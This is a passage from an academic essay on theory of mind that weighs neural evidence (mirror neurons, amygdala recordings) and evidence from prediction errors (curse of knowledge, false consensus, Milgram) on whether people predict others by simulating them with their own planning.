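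Grabenhorst and colleagues (2019) recorded single neurons in the amygdala while monkeys took turns choosing between objects that brought different rewards. *Primate amygdala neurons simulate decision processes of social partners* reports that some neurons tracked the values of the objects before a partner's choice and then signalled which one the partner would take. This activity resembled the activity that preceded the monkey's own choices, but occurred in separate neurons.

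These results support the view that brains value options for others much as they do for themselves. But planning also requires working out where each action leads, and a value signal does not show how the brain did that. In the successor-representation example, the café's value reflected routes the agent had already learned, so the agent did not need to search when it chose. Prediction errors like those Suzuki and colleagues found can train such stored values. Nicolle and colleagues' task comes closer to planning because people had to weigh an amount against a delay, but each option led directly to its payment. To find shared planning, researchers would need a task with several steps and evidence that the observer represents where each of the other person's routes would lead.

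Separate neurons also complicate the claim that observers reuse their own decision-making to predict others. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a case, due to Heal, in which one mechanism makes real decisions and another follows the same principles to make imagined ones. If simulation means reusing the same mechanism, the imagined decisions would not count as simulation. The monkeys' neurons may be arranged similarly, in which case an observer's predictions could depend on a second planner or store of values rather than the one that guides her own actions.

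Even shared neural activation, including that of mirror neurons, might not be simulation. Gallagher objects in *Simulation trouble* that it lacks the pretence that simulation theory requires and does not explain how people attribute states different from their own.

Gordon cites evidence about such differences from Tamir and Mitchell (2010), who asked people to judge the preferences of near-strangers, such as whether they would enjoy winter sports. The more a participant's answer differed from their own preference, the more active their medial prefrontal cortex was. Gordon takes this to mean that people start from their own preferences and then correct them. The same pattern could also arise if the brain retrieved both preferences from memory and registered the mismatch, and neither process would require planning.

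## Mirror neurons and motor simulation

In the monkeys' amygdala, separate neurons tracked the animal's own choices and its partner's. Mirror neurons, by contrast, fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another individual perform a similar one. One might expect to find such cells if observers use their own decision-making to predict what others will do.

Researchers discovered mirror neurons in macaques in 1992, in area F5 of the premotor cortex, which helps control hand and mouth movements. Some cells there, which neuroscientists had thought only controlled the monkey's own actions, also fired when the monkey merely watched an experimenter handle an object. *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (Rizzolatti, Fadiga and colleagues, 1996) proposed that this activity represents the observed action and is the basis for understanding it.

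Mirror neurons typically do not respond to an object alone, or to a hand miming a grasp without an object. Some respond only to an action that uses the same grip as the monkey's own, but most are less specific. For example, a cell that is active when the monkey grasps food with its hand may also respond when the monkey sees somebody else grasp food with their mouth.

### Hidden reaches and two kinds of grasp

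Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *I Know What You Are Doing*, tested whether mirror neurons respond only when the monkey sees the whole action. An experimenter reached for an object and grasped it, either in full view or with a screen hiding the end of the reach. He also made the same movement with no object there, again with and without the screen. With the screen in place, the real and mimed grasps looked identical and differed only in whether the monkey knew there was an object to grasp.

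The researchers recorded 220 neurons in two monkeys. Of these, 103 were mirror neurons, and 37 stayed in contact with the electrode long enough for the full test. When the screen hid the grasp, 19 of the 37 still responded, seven of them as strongly as in full view. They did not respond when the experimenter mimed behind the screen. Across the 37 cells, activity was higher after the hand had disappeared than while it was still visible, so it was not just a lingering response to the start of the reach.

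Fogassi and colleagues (2005), in *Parietal Lobe*, studied how neurons respond when the same movement serves different goals. They recorded from the inferior parietal lobule, a region connected to the premotor cortex, while monkeys either grasped food and ate it or grasped an item and put it in a container. Of 165 cells that were active during grasping, 106 fired more strongly before one outcome than the other, 77 of them before eating and 29 before placing. Control tests ruled out the type of item, the speed of the reach and the force of the grip as explanations.

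The monkeys then watched an experimenter do the same things. Of 41 mirror neurons, 23 responded more to a grasp that led to eating and 8 responded more to one that led to placing. These differences appeared before the experimenter's hand had moved on to his mouth or the container. The researchers also compared 19 cells' preferences during watching with their preferences during the monkey's own actions, and the two agreed in 16 cells.

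Fogassi and colleagues suggest that the cells form prewired chains, in which each motor act makes the next one easier. Seeing a grasp activates a chain, such as grasping and then bringing to the mouth, and the rest of the chain predicts what the other individual will do. But the grasp alone does not show which chain is the right one. In the experiment, the monkey could tell from the presence or absence of a container and, to some extent, from whether the item was food.

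### Where the goal comes from

The neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese and the philosopher Alvin Goldman first suggested in 1998 that mirror neurons play a part in reading minds, as Saxe (2009) recounts in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is*. They argued that when a monkey is about to grasp something, the cells' activity is a plan to grasp. When the monkey watches another individual grasp something, the same activity is still a plan to grasp, but the brain keeps it from causing movement and labels it as the other individual's. On this account, the observer works back from an action to the plan behind it by entering a matching state. Simulation theory predicts such a match, whereas theory-theory gives no reason to expect one. Gallese and Goldman proposed only that the cells were a primitive form of simulation, or an evolutionary precursor of it.

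In *Action mirroring and action understanding*, Csibra (2007) argues that the observer interprets the action before the motor system mirrors it, not after. In the experiment by Umiltà and colleagues, a process that only copied the visible movement would have responded the same way with or without the object, but the cells responded only when the monkey already had reason to think that the reach had a target. Similarly, the monkeys in the experiment by Fogassi and colleagues could work out the experimenter's goal from the container and the food.

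Bayes' rule shows how little the grasp itself may contribute. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the experimenter eats the food 8 times in 10 when there is no container, and once in 10 when there is one. If he grasps the food the same way whether or not he is going to eat it, the grasp is equally likely under both goals. After the monkey has seen the grasp, the probability that he will eat is therefore still 0.8 without a container and 0.1 with one.

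The grasp would be evidence about the goal if it varied with the goal. The monkeys' own wrists reached 68.4 centimetres per second when they were going to eat, compared with 62.8 when they were going to use a container near the item. If the experimenter's reaches differed too, and a fast reach was twice as likely before eating, then seeing a fast reach with the container present would raise the probability of eating from 0.10 to 0.18. Csibra argues that if the cells respond to small differences in speed, they are tracking movement and need not represent an intention, whereas if they respond to the container, the intention did not come from copying the movement. The first point is less convincing because speed can be evidence about a goal, but using that evidence would not require simulation either.

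Csibra also cites monkeys that spent two months watching experimenters pick up food with sticks. They never learned to use the sticks themselves, yet some of their mirror neurons for grasping by hand began to respond to the sight of a stick picking up food. Copying the movement could not produce this result, because the monkeys had no matching movement of their own. Csibra proposes instead that the brain first identifies the goal outside the motor system. The motor system then reconstructs how the observer would achieve that goal, which helps the observer anticipate the movement and coordinate with it.

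An inverse planning observer needs the probability of an action given a goal, and Csibra describes three ways to estimate it. The observer can rely on how often the action and goal have occurred together, use their own motor system to simulate which action the goal would produce, or judge how efficiently the action achieves the goal. Motor simulation is therefore only one possible source of this probability, and it is useful only when the observer knows the goal and has a body like the agent's. In the wall-and-gap example, the probabilities were calculated from efficiency, without any motor commands.

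### Predicting what the eyes will see

Proponents of predictive coding can reply to Csibra while accepting much of his evidence. On this view, the brain starts with a guess about the goal, uses it to predict the movement and how that movement should look, and compares the prediction with the visual input. Any error travels back up and changes the guess. *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* (2013) explains that mirror neurons would then fire because they help to predict the visual input, not because the input drives them. The account can therefore explain why they respond to a hidden grasp. Context can also influence the guess from above, which answers an older objection that a system driven only by visual input cannot choose between two intentions that produce the same movement.

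*Reflections on agranular architecture* (2013) uses the same framework to explain why people do not automatically copy what they see. When someone moves her arm, her brain predicts how the arm will feel in its new position, and she moves until the feeling matches. When she watches someone else move, her brain still predicts that feeling but gives little weight to the mismatch with how her own arm feels, so she does not move.

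Predictive coding thus makes mirroring part of a loop in which interpretation and motor prediction correct each other. The loop can still only distinguish goals that lead to different movements. If a man would pick up a cup the same way whether he meant to drink from it or wash it, both guesses produce the same prediction error, and the observer needs other information to choose between them. The account also requires a mapping from goals to movements, which a planner could produce or the observer could have learned and stored.

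### What a motor simulation simulates

Researchers often describe the brain's models of movement as "simulations". Herschbach (2008), in *The Concept of Simulation in Control-Theoretic Accounts of Motor Control*, asks whether simulation theorists use the word in the same sense as these researchers. He adopts Goldman's distinction between replicating a process and modelling it by computation. A scale model of the solar system replicates the planets' orbits by moving in a similar way, whereas a weather program calculates a storm's behaviour from the laws of physics without undergoing anything like the storm itself. Simulation theory requires replication, in which the observer goes through states like those of the person she is predicting.

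Herschbach applies the distinction to a computer model by Oztop and colleagues (2005), which uses one mechanism both to control a hand and to work out what another hand is doing. When the mechanism controls its own hand, it goes through these steps:

1. It starts with a goal, such as grasping a mug, and extracts the relevant measurements from the scene, such as the distance between hand and mug.
2. A movement planner turns the goal and the measurements into a desired change in the position of the arm.
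3. A forward model receives a copy of that command and predicts what the eyes will report once the arm has moved. Real feedback arrives late, so the prediction allows faster corrections.

To interpret another person's reach, the mechanism assumes a goal and runs the same steps without moving. It then compares the predicted sight of the hand with what is actually seen, and tries another goal if they do not match.

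Herschbach concludes that only part of this is simulation in the philosophers' sense. The observer's goal state and movement planner replicate those in the other person's brain, but the observer's forward model represents the other person's arm, which a brain process does not replicate. Oztop and colleagues had suggested that mirror neurons may be forward models. If so, they would be evidence for a model of how bodies move, which a theory-theorist could accept.

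Despite its name, the movement planner may not compare courses of action. Oztop and colleagues say little about how it works. A simple planner could move the hand a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, so that a hand 30 centimetres from the mug would be 24 centimetres away after one step and 19.2 after two. This rule would predict the path of a reach quite well without considering any alternative path. When the model interprets someone else's movement, it compares possible goals rather than possible actions.

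The model also does not explain why the other person wants the mug. A forward model that is accurate to the millimetre can predict the rest of his reach, but its prediction would be the same whether he was thirsty or tidying up. To predict, before he moves, that he will get up for the mug rather than take the nearer glass, the observer needs to know what he wants, what he believes is in each and how much effort he is willing to make. Inverse planning models use these quantities.

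### Athletes, missing limbs and infants

The best evidence that motor skill helps people predict others' actions comes from sport. Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues (2008) showed people films of basketball free throws, stopped at different moments, and asked them whether the ball would go in. Elite players predicted the outcome earlier and more accurately than novices, coaches and sports journalists, though the coaches and journalists had also watched a lot of basketball. The players could judge the shot from the shooter's body movements before the ball left his hand.

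The comparison with experienced watchers makes it likely that playing adds something beyond watching, although players and journalists may also watch differently. But everyone in the study knew what the shooter was trying to do. The players were better at predicting whether a movement would succeed, which depends on the hand and the ball. The study did not ask them to predict whether a player would choose to shoot or pass.

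If observers need to simulate a movement to understand it, people who have never been able to make that movement should have difficulty. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) tested a small group of people born with absent or severely shortened upper limbs. The participants varied somewhat, but they recognised, anticipated and remembered other people's arm and hand actions as well as people with typical limbs did. They also expected hands to avoid awkward positions, an expectation that researchers had previously regarded as a sign of motor simulation.

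A defender of simulation could reply that these people grasp things with their feet or mouths, and might use those movements to simulate a hand. The monkeys that responded to sticks make this plausible. But such an observer has the goal in common with the other person, not the movement, so the reply brings the theory close to Csibra's. The result is also compatible with the basketball study, because motor skill may improve predictions without being necessary for them.

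Infants provide similar evidence. Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Elizabeth Spelke (2019) studied three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for and pick up objects. The infants looked longer at a needlessly roundabout reach than at an efficient one when the hand changed the object's state on contact. They showed no clear preference when the person only picked the object up, so their expectation of efficiency was limited. But they had it before they could reach, so it cannot have come from their own skill at reaching. It might still have come from moving their arms and knowing something about effort, though that explanation is harder to defend for the 12-month-olds who expected a circle, which has no arms, to take the shortest path.

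These results are evidence against the view that goal attribution depends on replaying a movement the observer can make. They are compatible with planning, since an observer who cannot make a movement may still be able to judge how much effort it takes.

### Whether observers need mirror neurons

Gregory Hickok objected in 2009 that nobody had shown that monkeys need mirror neurons to understand actions, and that some people with brain damage can still recognise actions they can no longer perform. Supporters of the mirror neuron account reply that the cells provide an understanding "from the inside" that vision alone cannot supply. *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor mirror neurons* (Pomper, Shams and colleagues, 2023) points out that testing this claim would require defining that understanding in measurable terms, then interfering with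 the cells to see whether it is impaired.

Another objection concerns the origin of mirror neurons, which the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues is ordinary associative learning. A monkey or a baby often sees its own hand as it grasps something, so its brain links the sight of a grasp with the command for one. The link then works for other people's hands too. Some critics have concluded that cells with this origin cannot contribute to understanding. In *Learning to understand others' actions*, Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010) reply that this does not follow, because the brain may use a learned link to make inferences about other people. A cell's origin does not settle its function, but an observer who uses such a link to predict is relying on a stored association and not on a comparison of actions. Heyes and Caroline Catmur concluded in a 2022 review that brain areas with mirror neurons help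 people to distinguish details of an action, such as the type of grip, but not to infer intentions.

Pomper and colleagues tested the assumption, largely shared by both sides, that mirror neurons represent an action in the same way whether the monkey performs it or sees it. Two monkeys lifted, twisted or shifted identical-looking objects, and watched a human do the same. The researchers trained a program to identify the action from the activity of 177 mirror neurons. When trained and tested on observed actions, the program was right every time at the moment the object reached its final position. When trained on the monkeys' own actions and tested on observed ones, it was right in at most 50 to 60 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

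About 20 per cent of the cells used a shared code for part of the time, but the population as a whole does not represent an observed action as if the monkey were performing it. Pomper and colleagues suggest that the cells may instead track the pursuit of a goal from the observer's point of view. The goal might even be the observer's own, since the monkeys received water when the human succeeded. This result weakens Gallese and Goldman's argument, which depends on the match between the two states. It does not rule out planning by observers, since they could use a second planner for other individuals.

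### Reaching for an apple that has gone

*Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) proposed adapting the hidden reach to test whether mirror neurons represent an actor's reasons or only the physical situation. The experimenter sees an apple on a table, and then something blocks her view. Someone removes the apple while the monkey watches, and the experimenter reaches for where it was. Physically, she is reaching towards an empty table, as in the mimed grasp, but a human observer would understand that she is trying to get an apple she falsely believes is still there.

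In 2009, Saxe predicted that mirror neurons would not respond in the false-belief test. That result would fit her view that they make detailed predictions about physical events and do not represent mental states. But it would be hard to interpret if macaques cannot attribute false beliefs, because there would be no such attribution for the cells to reflect. A response would be more surprising, but it could also come from a learned rule that people reach for the place where they last saw something. Either way, the test concerns whether the cells' responses reflect beliefs, and an observer could represent a belief without planning from it.

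Saxe's 2009 review sets two conditions for neural evidence of simulation. The observer must reuse a mechanism that serves her own mental states, and she must base what she attributes to the other person on its output. Saxe accepts that mirror neurons meet the first condition but finds no evidence that they meet the second. She draws the same conclusion about fear. People with damage to the amygdala feel less fear and have trouble recognising it in faces, but they can still recognise it from posture and social context. One such patient recognised fearful faces normally when researchers told her to look at the eyes.

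Other brain regions seem to be necessary for attributing beliefs, but Saxe argues that they do not meet the first condition. In one task, a neighbour sees someone hide a passport in a pizza box. After the neighbour leaves, the person replaces the passport with scissors. A patient with damage to the left temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, had to say what the neighbour thinks is in the box. His answers were mostly wrong, based on how the box looked (pizza) rather than what the neighbour had seen. Yet he could correctly report what was inside. The damage had affected his ability to attribute beliefs but not his ability to form them, which one would not expect if both used the same mechanism.

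This is good evidence against the idea that people attribute beliefs by reusing the processes that form their own. It is weaker evidence about planning, because a patient who cannot represent what someone believes might still have an intact planner. Saxe also notes that Goldman did not rely on mirror neurons when he set out the evidence for simulation in his 2006 book, so simulation theory can be defended without them.

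The evidence for the motor system's contribution is therefore strongest for predicting how a movement will continue once the observer knows, or has guessed, its goal. These studies provide hardly any evidence that the motor system works out which goal or course of action a person will choose, and it had little opportunity to do so during the recordings. The experimenter ate food and put things in a container when there was one, so a monkey could have learned which action to expect in each situation.

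A revaluation test would be more informative. Suppose a monkey sees the experimenter taste a new food, spit it out, and then pick up another piece with no container nearby. If the monkey's cells for grasping to eat respond to a stored link between food and eating, they should fire as before. If they stayed quiet, the monkey would have taken into account how much the experimenter now valued the food. To find out whether it had also compared his options, researchers would have to change how much effort they took, for example by offering him two containers and blocking the way to the nearer one, and see whether the cells' activity predicted his choice the first time.

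## What egocentric and other errors reveal about prediction

An observer's mistakes may be more informative than her correct predictions, which do not show what method she used. If she uses her own decision-making to predict other people, as simulation theory proposes, she should go wrong where they differ from her. If she applies a theory of how minds work, she should go wrong where the theory is wrong or incomplete.

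### Three egocentric errors

People make an egocentric error when they attribute too much of their own mind to somebody else. One kind is the curse of knowledge, in which people who know something overestimate the chance that others will act on it. Birch and Bloom tested this in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), using a picture story and three groups of about 50 adults. In the story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. People who knew that the violin was in the red container put the probability that Vicki would look there first at 34 per cent on average, compared with 23 per cent among those who knew only that Denise had moved it. The bias did not appear when people knew that the violin was in a purple container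 that stood in a different place from where the blue one had been. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge misleads adults only when it points to a place where the other person might plausibly look.

Later studies found a much weaker effect. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of the experiment with 3,074 people. The difference between the groups averaged 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. A study would need 394 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small. Bridgers and Frank, in *Replication of ‘The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs’*, found no significant curse of knowledge among 225 people.

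In *Rethinking Egocentric Bias*, O’Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023) tested for the bias by tracking people's mouse movements as they answered. Participants watched scenes in which a woman had a true or a false belief about where some keys were, then moved the mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of two answers in the top corners. If people are biased towards what they themselves know, the mouse should drift towards the wrong answer when they report a false belief. Three experiments found no evidence of this. People do take longer to report a false belief than a true one, but O’Connor and colleagues note that they are often also slower to report where the object really is after a false-belief scene. The delay may therefore come from keeping two conflicting locations in mind. If adults have an egocentric bias in these simple tasks, it is probably small.

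The false consensus effect is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinions and choices. In 1977, Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT", and what percentage of other students would agree to do so. Students who agreed to wear the sign thought that 60 per cent of their peers would, while those who refused thought that only 27 per cent would (reported in Short and Riggs, 2016, *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*).

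An empathy gap arises when someone in one emotional or physical state tries to predict a decision made in another. Stich and Nichols describe an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler (1995) in which people examined an engraved mug, imagined that it was theirs, and predicted the lowest price at which they would sell it back. When the experimenters then gave them the mug, they asked for more than they had predicted. They had made their predictions without yet feeling what an owner feels, and the same difficulty arises in predicting another person.

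### Why one's own mind gets in

Simulation theory can explain these errors. To predict what Vicki will do, an observer has to pretend that the violin is in the blue container and keep their own knowledge out of the pretence. If some of that knowledge gets in, the observer will be more likely to predict that Vicki will look in the red container. Goldman calls this a quarantine failure. Saxe, who argues against simulation theory, agrees that it easily explains the curse of knowledge.

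In 2004, Epley and colleagues proposed a similar process called anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from their own view and move away from it, but often stop too soon. O'Connor and colleagues distinguish this from never considering the other person's view. In the director task, which Keysar and colleagues have used, a speaker who cannot see all the objects in front of a participant asks for one of them. Adults often respond as if the speaker could see everything. They may not have thought about what the speaker sees, in which case the mistake is not evidence of how they would have worked it out.

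If real and pretended beliefs can mix, other people's beliefs should also affect an observer's own actions. Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, tested this with a ball buried in a long box of sand. A participant and a second person saw where the ball was, and then the participant saw it moved to a new place. In the first two studies, participants searched slightly too close to the old place if the second person still believed the ball was there, but not if that person had also seen the move. The third study had more participants, and they did not know where the ball had gone. This should have made the other person's belief more influential, but the researchers found no effect. The first two results could also have arisen because participants predicted where the other person would reach, and this prediction interfered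 with their own reach.

Egocentric errors can also be explained without simulation. Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that one's own choice is legitimate evidence about other people, so some false consensus is statistically sound. Suppose a student considers every percentage of her peers equally likely to wear the sign, before taking her own choice into account. If k people out of n have agreed, Bayes' rule gives (k + 1)/(n + 2) as the best estimate of the share who would. Her own choice is a sample of one, so her estimate should be 2/3 (67 per cent) if she agrees and 1/3 (33 per cent) if she refuses. The gap of about 33 percentage points matches the gap between 60 and 27 per cent in the experiment.

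The more she knows about other people, the less her own choice should affect her estimate. After seeing four out of eight students agree, she should estimate 6/11 (55 per cent) if she agrees too and 5/11 (45 per cent) if she refuses. Students know a good deal about each other, so a gap of 33 points is probably too wide. But they may know little about who would wear a sign like that, and the calculation shows that a large gap can be reasonable without any leak.

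An observer who predicts with a theory can also make egocentric errors, if they fill gaps in their information about another person with their own beliefs. In 1997, Stich and Nichols imagined Nichols predicting whom Stich would expect to become president if Bill Clinton died. Nichols needs to know whether Stich believes that the vice president takes over and that Al Gore is the vice president. They have never discussed it, so Nichols assumes that Stich shares his beliefs. This assumption is usually right, but it will lead him to attribute his own knowledge to people who lack it.

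Short and Riggs object that this arrangement is needlessly complicated. A simulator starts from her own beliefs by default, whereas a theorist has to copy hers into a model of the other person and remove any that conflict with what that person thinks. But a simulator who pretends that the violin is still in the blue container also has to set aside everything she knows that implies otherwise.

Finally, people may have trouble suppressing what they know, whatever method they use to predict others. Saxe discusses WBA, a patient with damage to the left frontal lobe. In the pizza-box story, he nearly always said that the neighbour would expect the scissors that were really inside, whereas the patient with damage to the temporo-parietal junction had mostly answered pizza. WBA could attribute a false belief correctly when he did not know where the object really was, and he failed many tests of self-control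 that had nothing to do with other minds.

His errors would fit either a simulator who cannot keep her own knowledge out of the pretence or a theorist who reaches the right answer but cannot stop herself from giving the wrong one. Brain imaging favours a general difficulty with ignoring what one knows. Saxe and her colleagues found that regions involved in inhibition were as active when people read about an outdated photograph as when they read about a false belief. Both tasks require people to ignore what they know about the present, even though a photograph has no mind to simulate.

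Egocentric errors alone provide little support for simulation theory. Bazinger and Kühberger (2012) argue in *Is social projection based on simulation or theory?* that researchers need new methods to distinguish between simulation-based and theory-based explanations.

### Choices that people fail to foresee

Some prediction errors seem to be evidence against simulation. If people predict others by simulating them, their predictions should reflect the quirks of their own decision-making, including quirks they have never noticed. Stich and Nichols looked for quirks missing from people's predictions.

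One of Stich and Nichols's examples comes from Ellen Langer, who sold people lottery tickets and later offered to buy them back. People who had picked their own ticket asked for significantly more than those who had not. In a later study, observers watched a video of someone either choosing a ticket or being given one, and predicted the price that person would set. Those who saw the person choose did not predict a higher price. Stich and Nichols infer that the observers were using a theory that leaves out the effect of choosing. But the example is shaky, because Kühberger and colleagues have questioned whether Langer's result can be replicated.

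The mug experiment is a better example. People who imagined owning the mug and then used their own decision-making to price it should have arrived at an owner's price. But the experiment also illustrates the empathy gap, and a simulationist would say that people's actual lack of attachment to the mug affected the pretence. Both sides can cite the result as support because simulation theory does not specify which feelings a person can pretend to have.

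Stich and Nichols had described simulation as cognitively impenetrable, meaning that neither ignorance nor false beliefs about psychology could affect an observer's predictions. Heal agreed about ignorance but not about false beliefs. For example, an observer might correctly predict by simulation that a woman will turn down a job, then override that prediction because of a belief that the woman's best friend expects her to accept. An observer's anger could also change how the simulation runs. Stich and Nichols accepted the correction. But neither they nor Heal thought it explained the lottery and mug results, since nobody had identified a belief or emotion that would have distorted those predictions.

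Heal explains such errors by limiting simulation to cases where one thought leads rationally to another. Owning a mug does not make it a better mug, so the owner's higher price does not follow rationally from anything the observer can imagine. She gives the same explanation for why people fail to predict that shoppers choosing among identical nightdresses tend to prefer the one on the right.

It is hard to say what counts as rational. Heal allows for short cuts and habits of thought, and Stich and Nichols reply that this makes the restriction too flexible. They cite a story by Kahneman and Tversky about two men who arrive at the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, but the other was delayed and left only five minutes before the men arrived. When asked, 96 per cent of people say that the man who missed the delayed flight will be more upset, and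 they are probably right. But neither man could have done anything about it, so the second man's extra distress seems no more rational than the mug owner's higher price. Stich and Nichols suspect that Heal calls a reaction rational whenever people can predict it.

One proposal is to drop the appeal to rationality and say only that some mental processes respond to pretended beliefs and desires while others do not, leaving experiments to determine which do. This reflects what is known more accurately, but it lets defenders of simulation theory explain away any failure after the fact. Stich and Nichols acknowledge that theory-theory has the same weakness, because its defenders can always say that the theory people use is incomplete.

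### Errors in a particular direction

Saxe argues that the direction of people's errors can reveal more than the fact that they make them. When asked where a rubber ring will land after leaving a spiral water slide, many people draw a path that keeps curving. Someone who tested a small model of the slide might also misjudge the landing point, but her errors would fall on both sides of it. A consistent error in one direction suggests a false theory of motion, and Saxe thinks people's errors about minds show a similar pattern.

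Her main example from childhood is an experiment by Ruffman (1996). A child and an adult sit in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Both watch someone move a bead, hidden from view, from the round dish into a bag, but only the child knows that it is green. The experimenter asks the child what colour the adult thinks it is. The adult cannot know, though she could reasonably guess red or green. Most four-year-olds say the adult thinks it is red.

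If the children were simulating the adult, those who failed to set aside their own knowledge should have said green. Those who did set it aside should have said that the adult doesn't know, or chosen red and green about equally often. No child said yellow, so they were not answering at random. Saxe concludes that they apply the false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

Short and Riggs, who describe a version with a doll and sweets, offer a different explanation. To take the doll's point of view, the child tells herself to ignore the fact that the sweet is green. This leaves two possibilities, red and green, but she cannot yet suppress "green" for one purpose while using it for another, so she says "red". Experimenters could test this explanation by asking children to forget which sweet they saw and name a colour of sweet that might have come out of the round dish. If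 Short and Riggs are right, children should still avoid green, even though the question is not about anybody's ignorance.

Their explanation does not cover all the mistakes Saxe describes. In another experiment, one puppet could only see two cups of water, and the other could only touch them. Three-year-olds did no better than chance when asked whether a puppet could tell that the water was warm. They seemed to think that any contact with an object reveals everything about it. Children also understand that other people can want different things at least a year before they understand that others can believe different things. They have had beliefs and desires of their own all along, so Saxe attributes the delay to their concept of belief. A simulationist could answer that beliefs are harder to pretend, but would need an independent reason to think so.

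Adults also make directional errors. Kruger and Gilovich (1999) asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for bad events as for good ones, but expected their spouse to claim more of the credit and less of the blame. Students who did not know the couples expected even more self-serving answers.

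Short and Riggs point out that spouses overstated their share of both kinds of event, probably because people remember their own actions more easily than their partner's. They argue that observers failed to simulate this effect of memory. But an observer who merely left out this effect would expect roughly accurate answers and would have no reason to expect people to avoid blame. When researchers asked the students to explain their predictions, 83 per cent said, for at least one activity, that people would want to make themselves look good. The students may have thought of this reason afterwards, but it matches the direction of their error, and simulation does not predict that direction.

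### Calm observers

Short and Riggs's argument is stronger for cases where observers expect others to act more sensibly than they do. They propose that a simulator fails to reproduce a bias when she is not in the situation that triggers it. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, an experimenter ordered people to give a student what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Of 40 participants, 26 continued to the strongest shock. Milgram described the procedure to 14 Yale students, and none expected more than 3 people in 100 to go that far. The Yale students were reflecting calmly, whereas the participants had a man in authority telling them to go on, and many were extremely tense. If the Yale students predicted by running their own decision-making, they ran it without the pressure that made people obey.

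Short and Riggs apply the same idea to an experiment in which people received scores rating them good or bad at telling real suicide notes from invented ones. People went on believing the scores even after the experimenters revealed that they were fake. When Stich and Nichols asked their students to predict this result, the students were more often wrong than right. Yet observers who had watched a whole session through a one-way mirror also went on believing the scores. As Short and Riggs argue, this shows that people acquire the bias when their situation is similar enough. But the observers were judging ability, not predicting whether the participants would change their minds, so it remains unclear whether having the bias would have helped them foresee it in the participants.

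The proposal needs a test in which experimenters change the observer's state without changing her information. They could give some observers a mug before asking what price another owner would set. A simulator who owns a mug should predict a higher price, but so should a theorist who treats her own price as evidence, as in Dawes's calculation. To separate the two, experimenters could tell all observers, with or without mugs, what price they would each set as owners before asking for their predictions.

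Saxe allows that a hybrid account could explain all these errors if a theory of mind determined the inputs to the simulation. But this would remove much of simulation's appeal, which was that it didn't need a theory.

### When the planning itself fails

Most of these errors concern what goes into a decision, such as what somebody knows, wants or fears. Once an observer has decided where Vicki thinks the violin is, predicting where she will look takes hardly any planning. The sign, lottery ticket and mug cases each involve a single choice. An observer could make all of these errors whether she compared courses of action or looked up a stored answer.

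Errors that reflect the limits of a person's own planning would be more relevant. Gordon argues again in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025) that people interpret others with their own planning system. If so, they should mispredict others where their own planning fails. Suppose Anna looks three moves ahead in a puzzle and Ben looks six, and both know the rules, the goal and the position equally well. They watch an expert who is about to move a piece away from its target for a benefit that comes on the fifth move. If each predicts with their own planner, Ben should expect the move and Anna should not.

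If Anna often predicted moves she could not find herself, she would have to be using something other than her own planner, perhaps a mapping learned from watching experts. If she missed them, the result would be harder to interpret, because a separate planner for other people would probably share the limits of her memory and attention and might also stop at three moves. Researchers would learn more from people who plan equally far ahead but overlook different things. One person might tend to miss moves that lead away from the goal, and another might forget that a key works only once. If each expected others to make the same mistake they make themselves, that would be much better evidence that they reuse their own planner.

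In recent work on models of limited planning, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and Alanqary and colleagues did not compare people's judgments of an agent's mistakes with the mistakes the same people make when they plan. Their participants did recognise the agent's mistakes, so observers do not simply assume that everyone will follow the plan they would choose themselves. They might still use their own planner to work out what the agent should have done.

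According to Saxe, people expect themselves and others to follow the rules of logic, probability and utility more closely than they actually do. Observers who predicted behaviour by reusing their own planner, with all its usual flaws, would not make this error. The error could come from a more idealised planner kept for predicting others, or from a general rule that people behave sensibly. It therefore counts against simulation that reuses the observer's own planner unchanged, but not against prediction by planning.

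Short and Riggs suggest that observers may instead be reasoning slowly and carefully about people who decided quickly. The observers would then be using their own decision-making, but at its best. Experimenters could test this by giving observers very little time. If observers reuse their own planner, each observer's predictions should begin to show the mistakes that observer makes when planning in a hurry.

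Brain damage could provide a further test. Stich and Nichols point out that, if people predict with a separate theory, someone might make bizarre decisions or none at all and still predict other people's decisions normally. If people reuse their own decision-making, damage to it should impair both abilities in similar ways. Researchers could ask the stroke patients who attempted the Tower of London puzzle to predict another player's moves as well as make their own. A patient who planned badly but predicted new and difficult solutions well would be strong evidence against a shared planner. Similar impairments in both tasks would be weaker evidence for one, since a poor memory could make both tasks hard.

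## Whether prediction in new situations requires planning

People's errors can reveal how people predict, but animals and machines might predict differently. An argument that covers every predictor has to start from the task of prediction, and the best one concerns unfamiliar situations. A good predictor can predict what agents will do in layouts it has never seen, including when they pursue goals it has never seen anyone pursue there. In many of these cases, the right answer depends on consequences several steps ahead, as when an agent has to walk away from a gem to fetch the key that unlocks it. No predictor could store an answer for every case, because even a small grid has too many possible layouts. It seems to follow that the predictor must work out the consequences when it needs the answer.

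The last step does not follow, because a predictor without a table may still have a rule. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A heap of 18 counters allows 35,890 different games. A planner could search these and find that taking two is the best first move. An observer who knows that experts always leave a multiple of four can predict the same move from the remainder when 18 is divided by 4. Her rule works for heaps of any size, including sizes she has never seen, even though each correct move depends on consequences many turns away.

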